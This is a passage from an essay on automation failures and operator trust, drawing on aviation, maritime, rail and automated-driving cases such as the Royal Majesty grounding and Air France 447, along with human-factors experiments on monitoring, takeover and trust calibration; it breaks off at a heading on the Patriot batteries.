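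An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control its pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, gives the preliminary view that the movement probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other. The airline's mechanics responded as if a part had broken. They found a fault message for the second ELAC, replaced the computer, tested the system and declared the aircraft fit to fly, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026).

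Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a bit in its memory without damaging the chip. In its instruction to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus identified one combination of ELAC hardware and software, L104, as vulnerable. In the worst case, the elevators on the tail could move enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous software, L103+, before the next flight.

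About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. On 1 December, three days after the instruction, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. This was an impressive response to an event that had killed nobody, especially compared with the MAX, which kept flying for more than four months after a crash that killed 189 people. But Airbus had an easier remedy, because it could go back to an earlier version with a long record in service, whereas every version of MCAS on the MAX relied on a single sensor.

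Avižienis and colleagues would call the particle an external fault, which can harm a system only if the system already has an internal fault, or vulnerability. Replacing one ELAC with another that ran L104 would have left the vulnerability in place. Solar radiation is a normal part of flying at 35,000 feet, so the aircraft was well within its operating domain. If Airbus is right about the cause, the problem was a design that did not contain the effects of a flipped bit.

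Investigators have not yet confirmed that explanation. The European regulator replaced its emergency order in July 2026, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor". The American investigation was still open according to the latest records, which mention a concern about the computer's software design but don't attribute the event to the sun.

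In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains why a change of software could matter. Engineers normally protect aircraft against flipped bits by having several computers do the same calculation and compare results, or by having the software keep three copies of important data. Daniels used the second method when he helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that other computers did not cross-check and whose data had too little protection, but he says this is a guess. Because the event followed so soon after the software's release, he also thinks flipped bits are probably fairly common in flight and that most designs cope with them.

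### What counts as an automation failure

The mechanics at Tampa recorded a faulty computer, while Airbus later identified a vulnerable design. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an automation failure. In a typical laboratory experiment, the automation works well for a while and then stops or gives a wrong answer, and the experimenter measures how well people cope. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that this is too narrow a picture of how automation goes wrong in industry. They proposed a taxonomy that also covers failures in how people and automation work together, to help researchers design more realistic experiments. Their article drew 15 commentaries.

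One of these, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that automation can contribute to an accident even when it performs as designed, and that the main job of human factors specialists is to make sure the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. On this view, it matters more whether the display makes the mode change in the VNAV glitch obvious to the crew than whether the change was a fault.

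Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, prefer to sort failures by how the person and the automation interact, using an older distinction between practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge of how a system works. The MCAS crashes show why this could be useful. Pilots had a rule for a runaway stabiliser, but the stabiliser kept stopping and starting, which made it harder to recognise that the rule applied. They also lacked the knowledge to work out the cause.

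Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, widens the subject to failures in systems of many people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the boundary of the system expands, and compares the difficulty with the long argument over how to define trust. If the system includes the airline, the regulator and the training department, almost any accident is a system failure, and calling it one no longer helps anyone find the cause.

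Definitions of failure affect the evidence a pilot receives before she flies, though she can reasonably ignore this debate once the aircraft's nose is dropping, because she has to raise it whatever the cause. A manufacturer that counts only broken parts would record no automation failure at Warsaw. If it then told pilots that its braking system had never failed, the claim would be true but badly misleading. Anyone who quotes a failure rate therefore needs to state which events it includes.

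US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, avoids some of this difficulty by requiring designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The directive defines failure broadly. Besides malfunctions and coding errors, the causes it lists include human error, breakdowns between people and machines, and unanticipated battlefield situations.

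A case from the Iraq war shows why the rule needs both ideas. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile because of the way it was flying. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Engineers could dispute whether the Patriot itself had failed, but its crew had clearly hit something they did not intend to hit.

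The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what people intended, so it also covers engagements by weapons that work perfectly. Designers of drug pumps or trains could usefully define unintended behaviour in the same way. But the requirement to "minimise" unintended engagements is weak because it sets no limit, whereas aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours at least gives an assessor something to check.

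### Searching for unsafe commands

Engineers want to find unexpected behavior before it causes an accident. In traditional hazard analysis, they examine how each part of a system could fail, which works well for valves and wiring but can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover those accidents too. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whatever the reason for giving them.

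An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For an automatic level crossing, the loss is a death on the crossing. One hazard is a train arriving while someone is on the track, and another is a closure so long that people lose patience and go round the barriers. The analyst then draws a diagram showing everything that issues commands, what it controls and what information comes back. Finally, she checks each command against the four ways STPA says a command can be unsafe. The table applies these to the command to lower the barriers.

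| How the command could be unsafe | At the level crossing |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | A train reaches an open crossing |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The barriers come down with a car between them |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | People have too little warning, or wait so long that they go round |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The barriers rise after one train while a second is approaching |

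Each answer leads to a requirement. For instance, the controller must not lower the barriers fully while a car is between them, so the crossing needs a way to detect cars. The last step is to ask what could cause each unsafe command. The controller might have the wrong information about a train, or two controllers might operate the same barriers without coordinating.

This last step could have helped at the crossing near Witham. If an analyst had drawn Automatic Route Setting and the interlocking on one diagram and asked who could change the information about each train, they would have had a good chance of finding both the misleading "non-stopping" entries and the duplicated delay.

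There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. Bloomfield and Rushby mention work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied it to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Leveson has described a comparison on a nuclear plant's design in which only the analysts using STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had happened at the plant. That result is encouraging, but it involves only one accident, and Leveson is not a neutral judge of her own method.

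STPA can't stop people from misjudging a hazard that analysts have already found. Boeing knew that MCAS could activate wrongly, but it mistakenly assumed that pilots would deal with it in about four seconds. STPA might have helped, because the diagram would have included the pilot as another controller, and the analyst would have had to ask what information the pilot had. But somebody at Boeing would still have had to take seriously the fact that a test pilot needed ten seconds to respond.

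### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers what is known as the safety of the intended functionality. This includes hazards that arise because the design isn't good enough for some situation, or because people misuse the system in ways its makers could have foreseen. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway because its radar has picked up a metal bridge, even though the radar and brakes are both working.

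ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car may meet by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Engineers only need to confirm that known safe scenarios are safe. For known unsafe ones, they improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown unsafe scenarios are the hardest to deal with. Engineers look for them by driving on public roads, running simulations and combining awkward conditions. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can do something about. Waymo's trouble with freeway closures, for example, has been known at least since its cars drove into one.

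Engineers can't list the scenarios they haven't thought of, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method for this. Suppose testers have recorded *n* unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and that *n*₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once. Then:

chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁/*n*

If a test fleet has recorded 20,000 unusual events and 60 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 0.3 per cent. A larger fleet that meets 1,000 unusual events a day should therefore meet about three new kinds a day at first. Most of them may be harmless, since the formula measures only novelty. It also assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so the estimate would be of little use if the cars moved to a city with snow.

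Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes new monitors for the angle-of-attack sensors. Engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous generation of 737, found every case of sensor failure, and concluded that the monitors would have caught all of them. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence about other kinds. If the records covered 3 million flights, a kind of failure that appeared in none of them could still occur as often as once in a million flights, at 95 per cent confidence.

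An operator can't reasonably believe that her equipment will never do anything unexpected, because nobody could have evidence for that. She can reasonably believe that competent people have searched systematically for hazards, including those that arise when every part is working, and have tested their assumptions about what she would do. She also needs to believe that they will tell her what they find, which is the easiest of these beliefs for her to check. For example, the 737 MAX manual did not explain MCAS in October 2018, but a pilot in late 2026 can find out that changing the flight plan during a go-around may disconnect VNAV.

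## Believing that a failure will be noticed and put right

A pilot who knows every published quirk of her aircraft may still face a failure in flight. Expecting the crew to deal with it means believing that the system will announce the failure, that the crew will notice, and that they will have the time and skill to recover. These beliefs are separate, because an alarm can sound in an empty room, and a crew can notice a problem at once and still do the wrong thing.

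### Signalled and silent failures

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signalled if the system detects it and gives a warning, and unsignalled if it doesn't. The detector can also go wrong, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. Here, "silent failure" means any unsignalled failure. Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a failure in which the system stops producing any output. That kind is often easier to spot, because a blank screen is a sort of warning, whereas a wrong position on a working screen looks correct.

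A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Railway engineers usually achieve this by making trains stop when something breaks. Signals turn red and brakes come on, and a stationary train with a red signal behind it is in little danger unless it is in a burning tunnel. An aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so somebody must still fly it when the autopilot switches off. Its designers must either provide spare equipment that keeps working after a fault or rely on the pilots. A car can stop within seconds, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.

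### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Her autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. At 10.25 the next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where her officers thought she was. No one was injured.

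The receiver did signal the change, but the signals were easy to miss. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a series of chirps like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in total, and two abbreviations, "SOL" and "DR", on a small screen in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the abbreviations meant but had not seen them.

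The autopilot should have provided two more safeguards. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blanks or an unchanging position, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The autopilot also compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning, and would sound a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal.

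The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the figures from the same receiver. A separate radio system, Loran-C, showed the true position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The ship had drifted off her track by about half a mile an hour on average. The two systems could normally differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, but an automatic comparison that allowed for this would probably have sounded an alarm within a few hours.

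The officers had some reason to feel safe, because the navigation system had worked well for more than three years and earlier losses of the satellite signal had usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of checking the receiver, a pattern researchers call primary/backup inversion.

They had plenty of other clues. On the last evening, the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lane because it appeared when and where he expected it. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it, and he took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. Someone had left the depth alarm on its harbour setting of zero. Set to the usual 3 metres, it might have given him up to 40 minutes' warning.

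For nearly the whole voyage, the crew had the time and the skill to recover, and needed only to know that something was wrong.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 knew immediately that something was wrong. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night, at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. One co-pilot said at once that he had the controls. Eleven seconds later the other correctly said, "we've lost the speeds". The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

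In its final report, published in July 2012, the BEA reconstructs what happened in between. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to 38,000 feet, losing speed, and then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he mostly kept it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed displays were all working again by about the time the aircraft reached the top of its climb, so the original fault had cleared before the long fall.

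The warnings were loud but hard to interpret. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The pilots saw only a changing list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The stall warning was misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered it, so it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped, so a pilot who trusted it would have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

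Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and knowing what was coming.

The BEA's criticism extends well beyond the crew. The safety assessment classed a loss of airspeed readings as "major", on the assumption that pilots would keep control, diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. Boeing made a similar assumption about how fast pilots would react to MCAS. Before the accident the BEA investigated, other crews had lost their airspeed readings and had often not applied the procedure, but their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control. The BEA concluded that a crew that loses its grasp of the situation at the start may be unable either to control the aircraft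 or to diagnose the fault, and the assessment had relied on crews doing both.

### What monitoring experiments have found

Investigators know how each accident ended, which makes the missed clues look more obvious than they were. Experiments avoid this problem by giving many people the same failure. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 volunteers keep a cursor on a target, manage fuel tanks and watch engine gauges at the same time. Software corrected most of the faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to catch the rest. The software's reliability stayed constant for half of them, at either 87.5 or 56 per cent, and alternated between those two figures every ten minutes for the others.

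After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures. Over the whole experiment they caught about a third, compared with roughly four-fifths in the group whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to complacency. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether the reliability varied or not. This suggests that the busy volunteers had moved their attention to the other tasks, which may have been sensible. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody should call an operator complacent before working out how often she should look.

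Even the better software in this experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, 120,000 times the failure rate of an autopilot that failed once in 10,000 hours. Most operators of systems more reliable than that never see a failure, so almost anyone who does see one has never seen one before.

A few researchers have studied that first failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant just one failure in a half-hour session. Busy participants were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. In 1999, de Waard and colleagues put 20 drivers in a simulator of an automated motorway, where the system failed to react to a car that merged just in front. Only about half took over. Such studies resemble real work more closely, but they need many participants because each can be surprised only once.

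Most participants in the monitoring experiments were students or other non-professionals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent. Professional experience may not help much. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that airline pilots in a NASA simulator missed about half of the automation failures that no alarm announced.

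Another laboratory finding may not hold for professionals. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full nuclear control room simulator and did not find it. These operators work in crews, follow written procedures and train regularly, any of which might help them cope with failures. But studies like this usually have few crews and complicated scenarios, so they could miss a real effect.

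Even when professionals notice a failure, their response may depend on whether they expected it. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how 18 airline pilots responded to stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded promptly and consistently when these events came in the way they had practised, but more slowly and with much more variation when the events surprised them. A pilot's record in scheduled tests is therefore weak evidence of how she would respond to an unexpected failure in flight.

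### Taking over from an automated car

Some cars can drive themselves in certain conditions but still need the driver to take over on request. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of these takeovers and found that drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average. They were quicker when the request came as a sound or vibration, when they weren't holding a phone, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Most published times may therefore be shorter than a driver would need for her first takeover.

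Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, studied failures with and without a warning. Their analysis covers 50 drivers, averaging 26 years old, who each made four trips of about five minutes in a simulator. At a random moment on each trip, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. On two of the trips, the words "Warning: Please Brake" appeared when the car was less than five seconds from a collision. On the other two, the driver had to notice the tailgating without a warning.

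Drivers trusted the car less after the trips without a warning. The paper analyses their attitudes, including their belief in their own ability to recover, but not how many of them took over in time. Before the trips, 90 per cent agreed at least slightly that they could resume control if necessary, and 38 per cent agreed strongly. Afterwards, only 28 per cent agreed strongly. Four failures in about 20 minutes had reduced their confidence only slightly. That may be reasonable if they coped well, but they had also practised responding to the warning beforehand and had good reason to expect trouble, unlike a driver who has covered 50,000 miles without a failure.

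### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist, made the classic case for doubting that operators can rescue automation. The argument in "Ironies of Automation" takes up only a few pages and has four main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including what to do when the automation fails.
2. To take over, an operator needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, and both decline without practice.
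3. People can't keep watching effectively for something that hardly ever happens.
4. As automation improves, operators get less practice and have less to watch for.

If these claims are true, operators will be least prepared to take over from the systems that least often need them to. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in operator training.

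In many systems, operators are given the tasks left over from automation. Bainbridge describes them as left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support. This fits the co-pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over at night, in turbulence, without airspeed readings. But designers can also make the automation the backup, as on the F-16, where the ground collision avoidance system takes control when the pilot can't.

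The evidence on skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator and found their hand-flying a little rusty but mostly sound. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that those with less recent practice, such as long-haul pilots, flew less accurately. Both kinds of skill can decline, but the greater worry may be losing the ability to work out what has gone wrong, which pilots practise even less than landing.

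The experiments only partly support the premise that a person watching a system will notice when it fails. People who were busy with other tasks missed failures. The officers of the Royal Majesty, who also had other duties, missed two abbreviations on a screen for more than 33 hours. People who had nothing else to do in the experiments caught failures very efficiently, but the sessions were short and failures were frequent. That result therefore doesn't show that anyone could effectively watch a nearly perfect system through a night shift.

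The least settled question is whether operators do worse as automation improves. Most of the laboratory experiments found that they do, but the nuclear simulator study found no such effect. Training and teamwork may be able to prevent this decline. Bainbridge's argument is consistent with that possibility, because it ends with a call for more training.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent reply, questions specialists' tendency to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. For example, many of the crews who lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 coped without applying the official procedure, presumably by leaving a stable aircraft alone. Their success supports the view that people are valuable because they can improvise, but it also hid the danger from everyone responsible for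 the procedure.

### What a human backup is worth

Makers and regulators sometimes accept weaker evidence for a system because a person is supervising it. If the automation fails at a rate λ and the operator catches a fraction *c* of the failures, then:

rate of uncaught failures = λ(1 − *c*)

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours and its operator catches 90 per cent of the failures, so she misses one every 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the automation 100 times more reliable, but she gets so little practice that she now catches only half of its failures. She therefore misses one every 2 million hours. The system is 20 times safer than before, though it would have been 100 times safer if she had still caught 90 per cent. The table adds two other cases.

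| Automation fails once in | Operator catches | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 90% | One per 100,000 hours |
| 50,000 hours | 50% | One per 100,000 hours |
| 1 million hours | 50% | One per 2 million hours |
| 1 million hours | None | One per million hours |

On these invented figures, Bainbridge's pessimism is not always justified. If the automation became 100 times better, the system would be ten times safer than before even if the operator caught no failures. But if the automation became only five times better, a fall in the catch rate to 50 per cent would cancel the whole gain, and any further fall would make the system more dangerous than before.

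The same formula shows that a system can fall short of its safety requirement if an assessor overestimates how many failures operators will catch. Suppose a regulator will accept one uncaught failure per million hours. Without an operator, the makers would need about 3 million hours of failure-free running to show this with 95 per cent confidence. If the regulator accepts that operators catch 90 per cent of failures, the automation may fail once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of failure-free running is enough. But if operators catch only half, a system that just meets this weaker requirement will have one uncaught failure every 200,000 hours, five times the accepted rate. The assumption about operators needs good evidence because it replaces 2.7 million hours of failure-free running.

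Evidence that operators will catch a failure is much quicker to collect. If 29 operators each met an unexpected failure in a realistic simulator and all of them caught it, the makers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of such operators would do so. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 operators, all of whom would have to catch the failure. Either test is quick compared with centuries of running time, so it is hard to excuse a manufacturer that relies on its operators without testing them.

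The test has to include hard failures, though. Suppose that nine failures in ten are easy and operators catch 99 per cent of them, while the tenth is hard and they catch it only 10 per cent of the time. A manufacturer that tested only the easy failures would expect operators to miss one failure in 100, when they would actually miss about one in ten. Testers are also most likely to leave out the hard failures, because these tend to combine several problems. The BEA points out that a loss of airspeed can trigger many different sets of warnings, and that a simulator can't easily reproduce them all.

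### Keeping the catch rate up

The share of failures that people catch is not fixed at 50 per cent or any other figure. Defenders of human backup can argue that training, better alerts and better-designed work will keep it high, and there is some evidence for each of these.

Training works best when it includes surprises. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that airline pilots who had unpredictable and varied practice at handling faults did better in a surprise test than pilots who practised the same faults in a predictable form. Both experiments tested people soon after training, however, and a pilot may need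 the skill years later. American airlines have had to train their pilots in full stalls and unreliable airspeed since 2019, a decade after flight 447.

Better alerts would very probably have saved the Royal Majesty. The NTSB concluded that the officers would have known about the antenna problem shortly after leaving port if the receiver had had a working external alarm, or an alarm that kept sounding until someone silenced it. But operators soon discount alarms that sound too readily. According to the BEA, crews before flight 447 had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as spurious, because turbulence could set them off when the aircraft was in no danger. An alert also has to give useful information. The pilots of flight 447 had plenty of alerts, but a single message that the airspeeds disagreed might have helped them more than all the others.

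Managers can also change the work itself. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people who took back manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better at catching failures afterwards. Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, which gives screeners something to find and shows managers how many they miss. Most organisations rely on an assumption about how many failures their staff catch. A hospital or control room could measure this by staging failures in the same way, if it could do so safely.

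None of these measures helps if the failure leaves too little time to respond. A ship's officer with hours to spare can respond slowly, but even a well-trained driver has to act at once if she is two seconds from a bend. If operators in realistic tests can't respond quickly enough, the designers have to make the automation handle the failure on its own, and the assessor should give the operator no credit for catching it.

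## How closely operators' trust follows what a system can do

A driver who trusts her car too much looks away when she should be watching, so her chance of catching a failure depends partly on how well her trust matches what the car can do. If she trusts it too little, she gets no benefit from its automation.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Suppose route-setting software chooses a good order for trains in 90 of every 100 conflicts at a junction. A signaller who expects about 90 good choices is well calibrated. She overtrusts the software if she expects 99 and undertrusts it if she expects 60.

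Resolution is how finely an operator's trust varies with the system's capability. Suppose the signaller works at three junctions, where the software chooses well 65, 80 and 95 times in 100. If she expects 78, 80 and 82, her average is right, but her trust varies by only 4 points while the software's performance varies by 30. She will step in too rarely at the worst junction and too often at the best.

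Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator trusts a system's parts and modes separately. A drug pump might deliver doses very accurately but have an air-bubble alarm that is wrong nine times in ten. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity leaves the dosing alone and checks the tube for air when the alarm sounds. If the nurse's trust has low functional specificity, they trust the whole pump equally, and so trust the dosing too little or the alarm too much.

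Temporal specificity is how far trust changes when a system's capability changes. The Royal Majesty's officers had high trust in their navigation system, which was well calibrated on average over three years. But their trust did not fall when the antenna cable came loose, although the system's position was 17 miles off by the end. British signallers' trust in Automatic Route Setting is more temporally specific, as they rate the system highly in normal running and poorly during disruption.

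### Trust and self-confidence in simulated process plants

Many of the basic findings about how trust changes come from experiments that the psychologist Neville Moray ran with Bonnie Muir and John Lee, who later co-wrote the 2004 review. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control the pumps and heating by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked the participants how much they trusted the controllers.

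Muir and Moray (1996) found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate components. Participants' trust therefore reflected differences between components better than differences between functions of the same component. They used automation they trusted and monitored it less than automation they distrusted.

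Lee and Moray (1992) modelled how trust changed over time. It depended on the plant's recent performance and on whether a fault had occurred, but also on the operator's previous level of trust, so it took time to adjust. A simplified version, with invented weights, shows the effect:

trust now = 0.8 × previous trust + 0.2 × recent performance

If trust and performance both start at 100, and performance drops to 50 and stays there, trust falls to 90, then 82, then about 76. After ten steps it is still 55. The operator overtrusts the system throughout, even though she is learning from everything she sees.

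In 1994, Lee and Moray considered operators' self-confidence as well as their trust. Operators generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and took over when the reverse was true. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards one kind of control accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in their use of the three controllers.

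Operators therefore need to judge their own ability accurately, as well as calibrate their trust in the automation. Suppose an operator knows that the automation gets 90 decisions in 100 right. She gets 80 right herself but thinks she gets 95, so she will switch to manual control and make twice as many mistakes.

These plants had frequent faults and nobody could get hurt, so the results are better evidence of the direction in which trust moves than of how far it would move in a real control room. Lee and See report that trust changes substantially with the automation's capability in some people and relatively little in others.

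### Drivers' trust after a failure

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tracked drivers' trust in a simulated automated car through a failure. The 40 drivers, who had little or no experience of automated cars, each made three motorway journeys of about 15 minutes. The car drove itself while they watched YouTube, but they remained responsible for safety. Eight times on each journey, the researchers asked them over an intercom to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

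The first journey was sunny and uneventful. On the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and half the drivers' pay supposedly depended on their performance.

| Average per journey | Low risk | High risk | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% | 0.72 |

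The effect sizes express each change relative to the spread among drivers, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. That is plausible, but the drifting was also evidence that the car steered badly, so the drivers may have been reacting to how well it steered as much as to the danger. All the drivers also made the sunny journey first, so the order of the journeys may have affected the results.

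On the third journey the car failed seriously, twice swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced this early in the journey and the rest late. The researchers tracked recovery in the 20 drivers who had the failures early. Their trust fell after the first swerve, was already rising ten seconds after the second ended, and eventually recovered fully. Time had a large effect on their ratings, accounting for roughly a third of the variation (generalised eta-squared = 0.33). They also watched the road more after the failures, then went back to the video.

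Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). But with so few drivers, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The figures are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or up to 12 points less.

Ebinger and colleagues consider the gradual recovery of trust a drawback, because drivers lose the benefits of automation until they trust it again. But whether full recovery is good calibration depends on the fault. Trust ought to return if low sun had briefly blinded a camera, since the car would be as capable as before, but it ought to stay low if the steering software had a lasting weakness.

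The drivers had little evidence either way. After the second swerve, the car drove about 23 kilometres without another. By the 3/*n* rule, that distance shows only that the car probably swerves less than once in eight kilometres, and a rate of once in eight kilometres would be appalling. Full trust would not be justified until somebody found out why the car had swerved.

A quick recovery can be misleading. When a JetBlue A320 pitched down in October 2025, the autopilot corrected the movement within seconds, but the vulnerability that Airbus later identified would still have been there on the next flight.

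### False alarms and undertrust

Frequent false alarms can make operators trust a system too little, but an operator who doubts most alarms may be well calibrated. Suppose an alerting system checks a million pairs of aircraft, of which 1,000 are on course to pass too close to each other. If it catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it raises 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are false.

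| | Real conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| System sounds an alert | 990 | 9,990 |
| System stays silent | 10 | 989,010 |

Only 9 per cent of the alerts are real, because safe pairs of aircraft are so much more common than dangerous ones. Yet when the system gives no alert, it is wrong only about once in 99,000 cases. A well-calibrated controller would therefore be very confident that a pair is safe when there is no alert, but have little confidence in any one alert. She should still look at every alert, because checking takes seconds and missing a real conflict could kill hundreds of people.

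Real controllers seem to cope well with false alerts. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres. About 45 per cent were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent between centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real conflicts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

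The results for hospital alarms are less reassuring. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where only about 13 per cent of alarms in intensive care and 1 per cent on an ordinary ward needed action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had met more needless ones in the previous two hours. The difference may be that a controller can check an alert against the radar picture, while a nurse outside the room has to stop what she is doing and walk to the patient.

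Organisations can also lose patience with a warning and switch it off. The US Federal Aviation Administration had restricted a low-altitude warning system at Guam to reduce nuisance alerts. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to the island, killing 228 people. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the restriction as a contributing factor, because an unrestricted system would have alerted a controller about a minute before the crash.

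### The Patriot batteries and overtrust

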